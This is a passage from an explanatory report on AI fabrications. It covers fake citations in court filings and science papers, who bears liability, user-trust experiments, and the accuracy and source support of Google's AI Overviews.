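| New system, people use it more | 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 5 |
| New system, less checking and more use | 5,000 | 1% | 50% | 25 |

Less checking or more use alone would still let fewer errors escape than before, but together they raise the number from 10 to 25. Growth in use matters more because it has no obvious limit, whereas less checking can at most let every error through.

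Each use is safer even in the last row, where 0.5% of uses end in an escaped error, down from 1%. The error rate can therefore help someone decide whether to use a chatbot while being a poor guide for a judge who has to deal with everybody's mistakes. The harm per error can also rise, for example if people who used AI for emails start using it for court filings.

### Fabrications in court

Courts keep the best public record of AI fabrications that users failed to catch. Lawyers have to cite their sources, their opponents have a reason to check those citations, and judges often explain in writing what went wrong.

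Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and says that including them is a judgement call. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the US, where court information is easier to get.

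The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per week since the previous date | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 20 | eDiscovery Today |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 35 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 35 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 24 | Robert |

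Some of this growth could come from better searching, since Charlotin only started the database in April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better searching should have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024 too, and it hasn't. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Judges may also have missed more fabrications in the early years, before they knew to look for them, and searching their decisions later would not find those.

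However, Charlotin's count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the decline is probably due to delays in finding cases. If the quarterly counts use the date of the decision, 944 cases date from before 2026, about 250 more than the database held in mid-December 2025. Only some of those 250 can date from the last two weeks of that year, so Charlotin must have added many old decisions months later. Similar additions could offset the 19% fall between the first and third quarters, but they would have to be much larger to offset the drop in the fourth, which is on course for about 200 cases. Court records therefore support the claim that harm grew while models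 improved in 2025, but by late 2026 the number of new cases may have started to fall.

### Use, error rates and the cases nobody sees

Lawyers' use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Some people also use AI without intending to. In 2026 an English crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

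It is less clear that the error rate on legal citations kept falling. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. Some of the later court cases might therefore come from free models getting worse at this task. However, GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the newer models that Queen and Zou tested rarely invented citations, which fits Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline.

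Newer models also cited more cases per document, so a filing could contain more fake citations even at a lower error rate. The cases they cited were also less well known. Half of those cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Less familiar cases take longer to check, and opponents and court clerks have to look up the real ones as well as the fakes. The harm formula leaves out this work because it counts only errors.

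The number of recorded cases can't tell us how often AI fabricates citations, or even how often fabrications reach a court. It depends on three unknowns:

AI-assisted filings × share containing an escaped fabrication × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

A thousand recorded cases could come from 100,000 filings if 2% contained a fabrication and courts reported half of those. They could also come from ten million filings if 0.1% contained one and courts reported a tenth. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. A recorded case can also contain one fake citation or twenty.

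Even the number of recorded cases varies by source. In June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had warning notices on 889 and 797 decisions. The barrister Matthew Lee's count of confirmed or suspected UK cases reached 100 in late October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

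### What one set of fake citations cost

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, asked a New York federal court to dismiss a trademark suit brought by the toy company Flycatcher. His brief cited at least 13 cases that didn't exist and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he could no longer afford the database he needed to verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check his new draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors. MacMull then reported them to the court.

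Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that she then ordered Feldman to explain himself, and his explanation attributed a quotation to a real case that didn't contain it. A Google search traced the words to an article on a law firm's website. She reminded him in July that he had to verify his citations, but the brief he submitted in August cited another case that didn't exist. He had correctly cited the right case in an earlier letter.

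In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's submissions and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. Its remedy now is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a later order, in what appears to be the same case, requiring the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the fabrications. The court issued several orders, held a hearing and wrote a long opinion on the matter over more than seven months.

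*Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that Feldman argued "only" 14 of his 60 cases were hallucinations. That is an error rate of 23%, but a much lower rate would probably not have changed the outcome. Failla ended the case because he kept filing citations he refused to verify. She had no objection to lawyers using AI for research.

Most of the harm therefore came from how Feldman responded, and few lawyers face such severe consequences. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The harm from an escaped error depends partly on what the user does after someone finds it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

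### Invented references in science

Researchers can estimate how often fabrications end up in finished scientific papers because they can count all the references as well as the fake ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. They couldn't find a small share of the titles even in papers from before chatbots, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. That share was stable until late 2022 and then rose. They attributed the increase to AI and estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

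By August 2025, invented references made up 0.21% to 0.39% of all references in three of the collections and 1.91% in the fourth, SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. Most affected papers contained only a few. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and fields that used more AI in their writing had more invented references. Growing use of AI would produce this pattern, though a correlation between fields can't rule out other causes.

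Zhao and colleagues also estimated that, on the preprint server arXiv, 78.8% of non-existent references got past the moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints were still there when journals published the papers. Peer reviewers seldom look up every reference.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a similar trend with a different method. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The share of affected papers grew tenfold in about three years, while the leading models became much less likely to invent references.

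The two studies give very different rates of fabricated references. The *Lancet* figures imply roughly one in 16,000 in 2025, assuming that papers that year had typical numbers of references and fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimated about one in 370 for published biomedical papers that August. Topaz and colleagues may have missed many fabrications, and Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real references that are hard to find. Detection errors can be even larger than this gap. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first put the share of fake references in 50 surveys of AI research at 17%, then corrected it to about 0.14% after rechecking the source files.

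Most invented references probably do little harm. A reader who looks one up loses a few minutes, and the citing paper's conclusions may not depend on it. But an invented precedent in a court filing can cost thousands of dollars, so a count of fabrications measures total harm poorly unless it separates the serious ones from the trivial.

### Why the penalty falls on the user

Outside the courts, the best-known cases involve people and firms whose work depends on their credibility. Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a A$440,000 report, according to press coverage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In 2026 a reporter lost their job over invented quotations, and Rosenbaum lost speaking events over the quotations in *The Future of Truth*.

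In all of these cases, someone had put their name to the text, and the fabrication was much easier to prove than to find. Rosenbaum's editors didn't know which of hundreds of statements to doubt, but Kara Swisher only had to read the words attributed to her. A bad forecast or a weak argument leaves room for debate about whether the author was careless, but an invented quotation doesn't, because the person quoted either said it or didn't.

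A proven fabrication also makes readers doubt the rest of the work. If an author included one quotation without checking it against the source, readers can't assume that the author checked the others, even if 99% of them are real. This is why "only 14 out of 60" was a poor defence, and why an AI's low error rate does little to protect the person who signs its work.

As far as is publicly known, the AI's developer paid nothing in any of these cases. US courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used. That gives lawyers a strong reason to check their filings, but developers have less reason to prevent errors than if they had to pay for them.

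On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked sources made the connection. *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews* reports that the court treated the overview as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the results themselves.

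The official text, LG München I (2026), sets a fine of up to €250,000 each time Google repeats the banned claims. The injunction doesn't compensate the publishers for damage already done, and any fine would go to the state. Google said it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital.

The ruling probably wouldn't help someone like Feldman. The publishers hadn't asked Google anything and had no chance to check the summary before other people read it, whereas a lawyer chooses to submit a citation to a judge. The German and American courts both held responsible whoever presented the false statement to others. If higher courts agree, developers may be held responsible for false statements they publish about other people, but users will still be responsible for those they repeat under their own names.

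### Hidden cases, human errors and benefits

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database as a tiny fraction of US litigation. About 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. The database is a selected sample. It makes fabrications look more typical of AI-assisted work than they are, because nobody reports a brief whose citations are all real. But it also omits fabrications that nobody caught, so the total could be much larger than the recorded number.

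People also make mistakes without AI, so only the additional errors count as harm from AI. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, it found more than ten citation errors that the briefs' authors had missed. But these were slips in citing real cases, such as giving a volume number as 216 instead of 276. Fabricated citations were extremely rare before generative AI, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate already subtracts the references that they couldn't match before 2023. Nearly all invented sources are therefore additional harm. That is harder to say of misquotations and misread cases, which lawyers produced long before chatbots.

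The harm formula also leaves out what people gain from AI. In the invented example, 4,000 extra uses came with 15 more escaped errors. If each escaped error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, the extra errors waste 150 hours, or 2.25 minutes per extra use. People would be better off if each extra use saved more time than that. If an escaped error wastes 100 hours, each extra use has to save more than 22.5 minutes. Total harm can grow while the benefits grow faster, so a rising number of court cases isn't enough to show that lawyers should stop using AI.

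However, the benefits and harms often go to different people. About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They may gain the most from AI, because many can't afford a lawyer, but they are also the least able to spot a fake case and often have no access to commercial legal databases. When they don't check that the cases are real, the other side's lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do it, even though they gained nothing from the time AI saved.

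Automatic checking could reduce the share of fabrications that escape without giving up those benefits. In the same test, GPT-5 with search tools caught every planted citation to a non-existent case, but it also raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it caught 84.4% of planted errors of all kinds, with an F1 score (a measure that combines errors caught with false alarms) of 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were justified, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the test contained a planted error. Errors are presumably rarer in real filings, so an even smaller share of warnings would be justified there, and someone would still have to look up each flagged citation.

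## Whether users learn a system's accuracy from experience or announcements

If people quickly learn how accurate a system is, they should trust each better model a little more and remain cautious only when the stakes justify it. If they learn slowly or not at all, overtrust and distrust could both persist however accurate the systems become. Someone who got a fake citation in 2023 may still distrust models that rarely invent one, while someone else keeps accepting whatever a much worse model writes.

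People can learn from experience, by finding out which answers were right, or from what developers and journalists tell them.

### Learning from feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on learning from experience. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in most cases OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

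| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Switched after four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they got none. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be chance, although it looks as if people preferred the adviser that was always wrong.

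The first two experiments ended on the question each student had been least sure about, which partly explains why so many students switched. The third ended on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser there was wrong in every final conversation, even if it had been right in the previous four.

This makes the 67% figure less reassuring. These students had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and two thirds of them then gave up a right answer because of its advice. Only 38% of students with the same adviser but no feedback did so. The researchers had not planned to test this comparison, but it suggests that people are more likely to miss a rare error when they can see the adviser's good record.

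The students who switched had good reason to side with the adviser. Feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that all four of the adviser's were right.

### Why people learned so little without feedback

Even without feedback, people could in principle judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a user is right on a share u of two-choice questions and an AI is right on a share a, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on a share

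ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

of the questions. A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 99% accurate AI on 89% of questions and with an 80% accurate one on 74%, a difference that they might notice. But if u is one half, the formula gives 50% whatever the AI's accuracy. Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in this position. They picked two questions that each person had got right and two that the person had got wrong, and the adviser agreed with two of the four answers whether it was always right or always wrong.

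So the experiments probably understate what people can learn about a chatbot's accuracy in their own field, and are closer to what they can learn about it in other fields. But even an expert would struggle to notice an improvement when error rates are already low. A user who is right 90% of the time, for example, would agree with a 95% accurate AI on 86% of questions and with a 99% accurate one on 89%.

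Participants picked up some signs of falsehood. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser were persuaded 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Yet students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the final conversation. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-right adviser as less often wrong than the others, but then followed all three about equally. People may suspect an answer without concluding that its source is unreliable, or they may reach that conclusion and still not act on it.

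### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, people sided with the AI in 83% of their first disagreements, before it had any track record. This rose to 90% after the AI gave four right answers, which was not a statistically significant increase, but fell to 55% after it got two out of four wrong.

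The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it. The 83% came mostly from conversations in which the AI was right, but the AI was right in only about half of the final conversations. Reliance rose from 74% in first conversations with the same mix of true and false answers to 90% in the final ones (p = 0.041). This analysis was exploratory, and the rise was no longer significant against a broader baseline. The third experiment also suggests a gain, since people who received feedback on a good adviser switched more often than people who received none. When reliance starts at 80% or 90%, it has little room to rise.

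Persuasion also explains part of the high starting point. In the third experiment, students who saw only a one-line message naming an answer, with no argument, switched to it 17% of the time in the final round, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation. People can accept an argument that sounds convincing without much trust in its source. Most participants had also presumably used chatbots before, so their initial trust may have built up over years of use.

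Each participant had only five conversations in one session, with no reward for being right. The experiments tested no error rates between zero and 50%. They show that people can tell a good adviser from a terrible one when someone grades the answers for them, which is far easier than telling a good chatbot from a slightly better one.

### What users say about their own trust

Users of real chatbots describe a milder reaction. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, 187 of whom used language models. Among these users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

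The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context instead of distrusting everything. This fits the roughly one quarter of respondents who decided whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter. But only 11% said they deliberately varied their trust in the system from one situation to another, about a third as many as reported a significant overall loss of trust.

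Unchanged trust is hard to interpret. A user who already expected one answer in ten to be wrong has no reason to change their mind after finding a wrong one. A user who forgets the error by the next day would also report unchanged trust. Others may not have noticed an error to learn from, since 18% said they had never come across a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. GPT-4o made major errors often enough that many of these users had probably received false answers without noticing.

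Some respondents lost trust while filling in the survey, after reading its example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", although ChatGPT's accuracy had not changed. The example may have corrected an overly optimistic belief, but it did not show the respondent how often such errors occur.

### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people keep believing a model's published accuracy figure once they have seen the model perform. Participants read about pairs of people at real speed-dating events and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Halfway through the 40 predictions, they learned how often they and the model had been right.

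In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions, which were 80% accurate in the first half. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others had read no figure. The stated figure explained about 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

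It was sensible to keep giving the stated figure some weight, because 20 predictions are a small sample. A 90% accurate model will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, and a 60% accurate model will get 16 or more right about 5% of the time.

Two further experiments gave people stronger evidence of the model's accuracy. When the model got only 11 of the first 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than people who had read 60%. When it got all 20 right, the stated figure still affected trust, although a model that is really 60% accurate would get 20 in a row right only about once in 27,000 attempts. Observed accuracy also affected trust, whatever figure people had read. People therefore learned from both sources, but some still believed a low published figure after their own experience had made it very implausible. If the same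 holds for chatbots, users might continue to distrust one with an old reputation for inventing things even after seeing it give many accurate answers.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model with themselves. They tended to trust it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. If chatbot users do the same, their trust will depend on whether the chatbot seems to know more than they do. On most subjects, it would seem to know more whether it was wrong 5% of the time or 1%.

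Published accuracy figures have other drawbacks. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trying to spot deceptive text with a model's help trusted the model more when given any figure for its accuracy, even one of only 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make an accuracy figure easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system.

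People can also notice an improvement without trusting the system more. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which about 150 people saw an image-detection system become more accurate, less accurate or stay the same over several rounds. The researchers detected no effect of the change on trust. But among participants who corrected the system's mistakes, those who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was updating correctly than those who saw no change. A larger experiment might have found a small effect on trust, but this one gives no sign that trust automatically rises with accuracy.

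Published figures should matter more as errors become rarer, because users then learn less from experience. Suppose an update cuts the share of answers with an error from 5% to 1%, and a user checks 20 answers. The chance that all 20 are correct is 36% before the update and 82% after it. Seeing 20 correct answers is therefore only 2.3 times as likely with the better model, so it is weak evidence of improvement even though the update removed four fifths of the errors.

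### Updates that change where a system fails

People also learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

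Suppose the AI assesses 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients, and the doctor catches them by reviewing every younger patient's case. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all are about elderly patients, and the doctor accepts the AI's predictions for them without review. The doctor now misses 20 mistakes instead of none, although the AI makes 60% fewer mistakes and the doctor works just as hard.

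Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who labelled 150 objects in a game with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label, or pass up the reward and have the game compute the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85% for some workers.

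Workers earned more after an AI update that introduced no new kinds of error. But if the update shifted errors to different cases, they earned less than workers whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn where the AI made mistakes.

The payments show why. In the simplified version below, the old AI gets 20 of 100 objects wrong, all of them blue squares. The new one gets 15 wrong, and either all 15 are blue squares or all 15 are objects the old one got right.

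| What the worker does | Old AI | New AI, errors still among blue squares | New AI, errors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything except blue squares | 320¢ | 320¢ | 20¢ |
| Knows exactly where the current errors are | 320¢ | 340¢ | 340¢ |
| Accepts everything | 0¢ | 100¢ | 100¢ |

If the pattern of the AI's errors changes, a worker who relies on the old pattern does worse than one who knows nothing about the AI and accepts every label. Each object labelled using the old pattern loses the worker 3 cents on average, while each one labelled using up-to-date knowledge gains only a fifth of a cent. The worker therefore needs 15 up-to-date labels to make up for one outdated one.

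An update can easily introduce new errors, because standard training doesn't preserve what the older model got right. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always more accurate overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

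Chatbots can also get worse at a task while improving overall, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found with GPT-5.1 and legal citations. A lawyer who had found the best GPT-4o release dependable would have expected too much of the newer model.

But an update can only invalidate what a user has already learned about a system's errors. The workers' game had a simple pattern and immediate feedback, while a chatbot's errors are hard to predict and often go unnoticed. Someone who never knew where a chatbot failed will benefit from a lower error rate. The danger is greatest for experienced users who have learned which answers they can safely leave unchecked.

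### Advertised accuracy and launch complaints

Only accurate announcements help people learn how accurate a system is. In 2023 and 2024, companies selling AI legal research tools made strong claims about them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said that its assistant did not make up facts. These tools retrieve legal documents and give them to a language model along with the question, so it can answer from the documents instead of from what it learned in training.

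In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as supporting a claim. By that measure, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines jurisdictional.

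LexisNexis's advertising promise was about linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, so the measurements contradict the promise less directly than they seem to. A lawyer who read the slogan as a promise about the answers would still have been badly misled. The researchers also wrote their questions to find weaknesses, so everyday questions may have produced fewer errors. A LexisNexis executive said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate", according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model that Magesh and colleagues used for comparison.

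These figures are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) says the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. A lawyer who still assumes that one answer in six is false may now misjudge the products as badly as one who believed the advertising in 2024.

This study did not measure whether the claims changed how lawyers worked. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that such claims influence new users most, because they have no experience to weigh against them. Being told an error rate that is too low can do harm, as it did with Lijo's AI reviewers, which mostly stopped checking. Lawyers often get feedback late, when an opponent or a judge looks up the citation.

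When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the model hallucinated less than its predecessors. About a month later, Futurism contrasted that claim with users' complaints. One Reddit user said they had found wrong information on basic facts "over half the time". GPT-5 had given Poland's GDP as more than two trillion dollars, about twice the true figure. The user noticed only because the number looked too high, and wondered how many other errors they had accepted. Two trillion dollars is roughly Poland's GDP after adjusting for its lower prices, so the model may have mislabeled a real statistic, which is a particularly hard kind of error to spot.

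Anecdotes like this can't show whether GPT-5 was better or worse than the model it replaced. The Reddit user did not report asking the older model the same questions. ChatGPT also has so many users that any launch will produce complaints. Jones and colleagues cite more than 700 million weekly users. If each asked one question and 1% of the answers had a major error, seven million people would get one. The most striking cases would spread online, and readers would learn that the new model makes mistakes but not how often it makes them.

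### What would settle the question

None of these studies followed real chatbot users across an announced improvement. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people once and call for research that tracks trust over time, including through software updates. Bansal and colleagues came closest, but their workers played a game in one sitting, and the AI was wrong 20% of the time before the update and 15% after.

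Most of the other experiments also used error rates of 10% or more. One exception is *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), in which people trusted a 97% accurate classifier more than a 76% accurate one. That result shows that people can tell a good system from a mediocre one, but chatbot users today more often need to distinguish good systems from very good ones.

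A better experiment would give people an assistant for their ordinary work over several months. Partway through, the researchers would cut the share of answers with an error from 5% to 1%. They would tell some users nothing, give others the true figures and give a third group an exaggerated claim. Some people in each group would learn of errors at once and others a month later, as a lawyer might. If people learn from experience, the three groups' checking habits should converge as feedback comes in. If announcements matter more, those habits should continue to differ. If neither has much effect, people should keep checking about as much as they did before the update.

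The experiment would have to be long. At a 1% error rate, a person needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which takes about 12 weeks at five answers per working day. If 130 people each received around 300 answers, they would see about 390 errors in total. That is enough to estimate the share of errors they accept to within five percentage points, if the errors are independent. Testing three kinds of announcement with two feedback delays would require six groups of that size, or nearly 800 people, and the developer would have to keep the model unchanged for the whole period.

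## Whether citations help users catch fabrications

A user who doesn't know how often a chatbot is wrong can still check a particular answer, and citations should make that easier. But a citation exposes a fabrication only if the user looks at the source and the source is right.

### How a cited answer goes wrong

Most systems that cite sources follow the three steps described in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026). As in the AI legal research tools, the system searches for relevant pages and a language model uses them to write an answer. The system then attaches links to individual sentences or to the whole answer. The links don't show everything the system used, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating them as a complete record of what the system retrieved.

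A chatbot that writes references from memory may cite a work that doesn't exist, as in the court filings. This error is the easiest to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. A chatbot that searches first makes this error less often but can still make subtler ones. It may misread a passage or add a detail from memory, so that the link leads to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that better citations make checking easier but don't remove the need for it, since even a correctly cited passage can be false or misleading.

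Google's AI Overviews have failed in several of these ways. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 *New York Times* report, gives examples in which clicking the links would have had very different results:

- Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, so one click would have exposed the error.
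- Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it was 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook page had no date, a travel blog was vague and a Wikipedia page gave both years. Someone who read all three would have known that the date was in doubt, but not which year was right.
- Thomas Germain, a podcast host, wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and ranked himself first among technology journalists. A day later Google repeated the claim. Anyone who checked it against his post would have found full support for it.

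In the hot-dog case, checking would have made the user more confident in a false answer. To avoid this, the user has to judge the source as well as read it, which is harder when the source is unfamiliar. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, found that the 25 most cited websites received only 23.8% of citations. Government sites in that group received about 8% of all citations. Citations outside the top 25 were spread over a long list of sites, many of which the systems cited only once or twice.

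Even a source with a poor reputation may be a weak sign of error. Facebook was the second most cited source in the analysis that the *Times* commissioned. Google's overviews cited it 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were not. If 9% of overviews are wrong, a Facebook citation should raise a user's estimate of the chance that an overview is wrong only to about 12%.

### More accurate answers with less support

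For that analysis, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when the overviews used the Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The overviews gave the correct answer 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. But the share of correct overviews whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) in October to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44) in February.

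| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

This made a failed check less informative. Suppose a user rejects every overview that its links don't fully support. In October, up to 32% of the rejected overviews would have been wrong (15 out of 46). In February, at most 15% would have been (9 out of 60), so at least 85% of the user's rejections would have been mistakes. A user who kept finding that unsupported answers were right might reasonably stop caring whether the links support an answer.

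The 56% figure sounds worse than it is, though, because an overview failed if any of its sentences lacked support, even one about a side detail. An overview could therefore fail when its links confirmed the fact the user asked about. Oumi reports that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. If Gemini 3 also wrote longer overviews, more of them would fail even if each sentence were as well supported as before.

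Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages. It compared the overviews with those passages alone, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the same page that a user who read the whole page would have found. It also used AI models to judge both accuracy and support. It checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few mistakes. But one wrongly flagged sentence fails a whole overview, so a model that wrongly flagged even 2% of supported sentences would fail about 18% of fully supported overviews with ten sentences.

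Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected to using one AI to grade another. It also said that the test questions, which came from OpenAI's SimpleQA, don't reflect what people search for, and that some of the test's answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Wrong reference answers would distort only the accuracy figures, because the study checked support by comparing each overview with its links.

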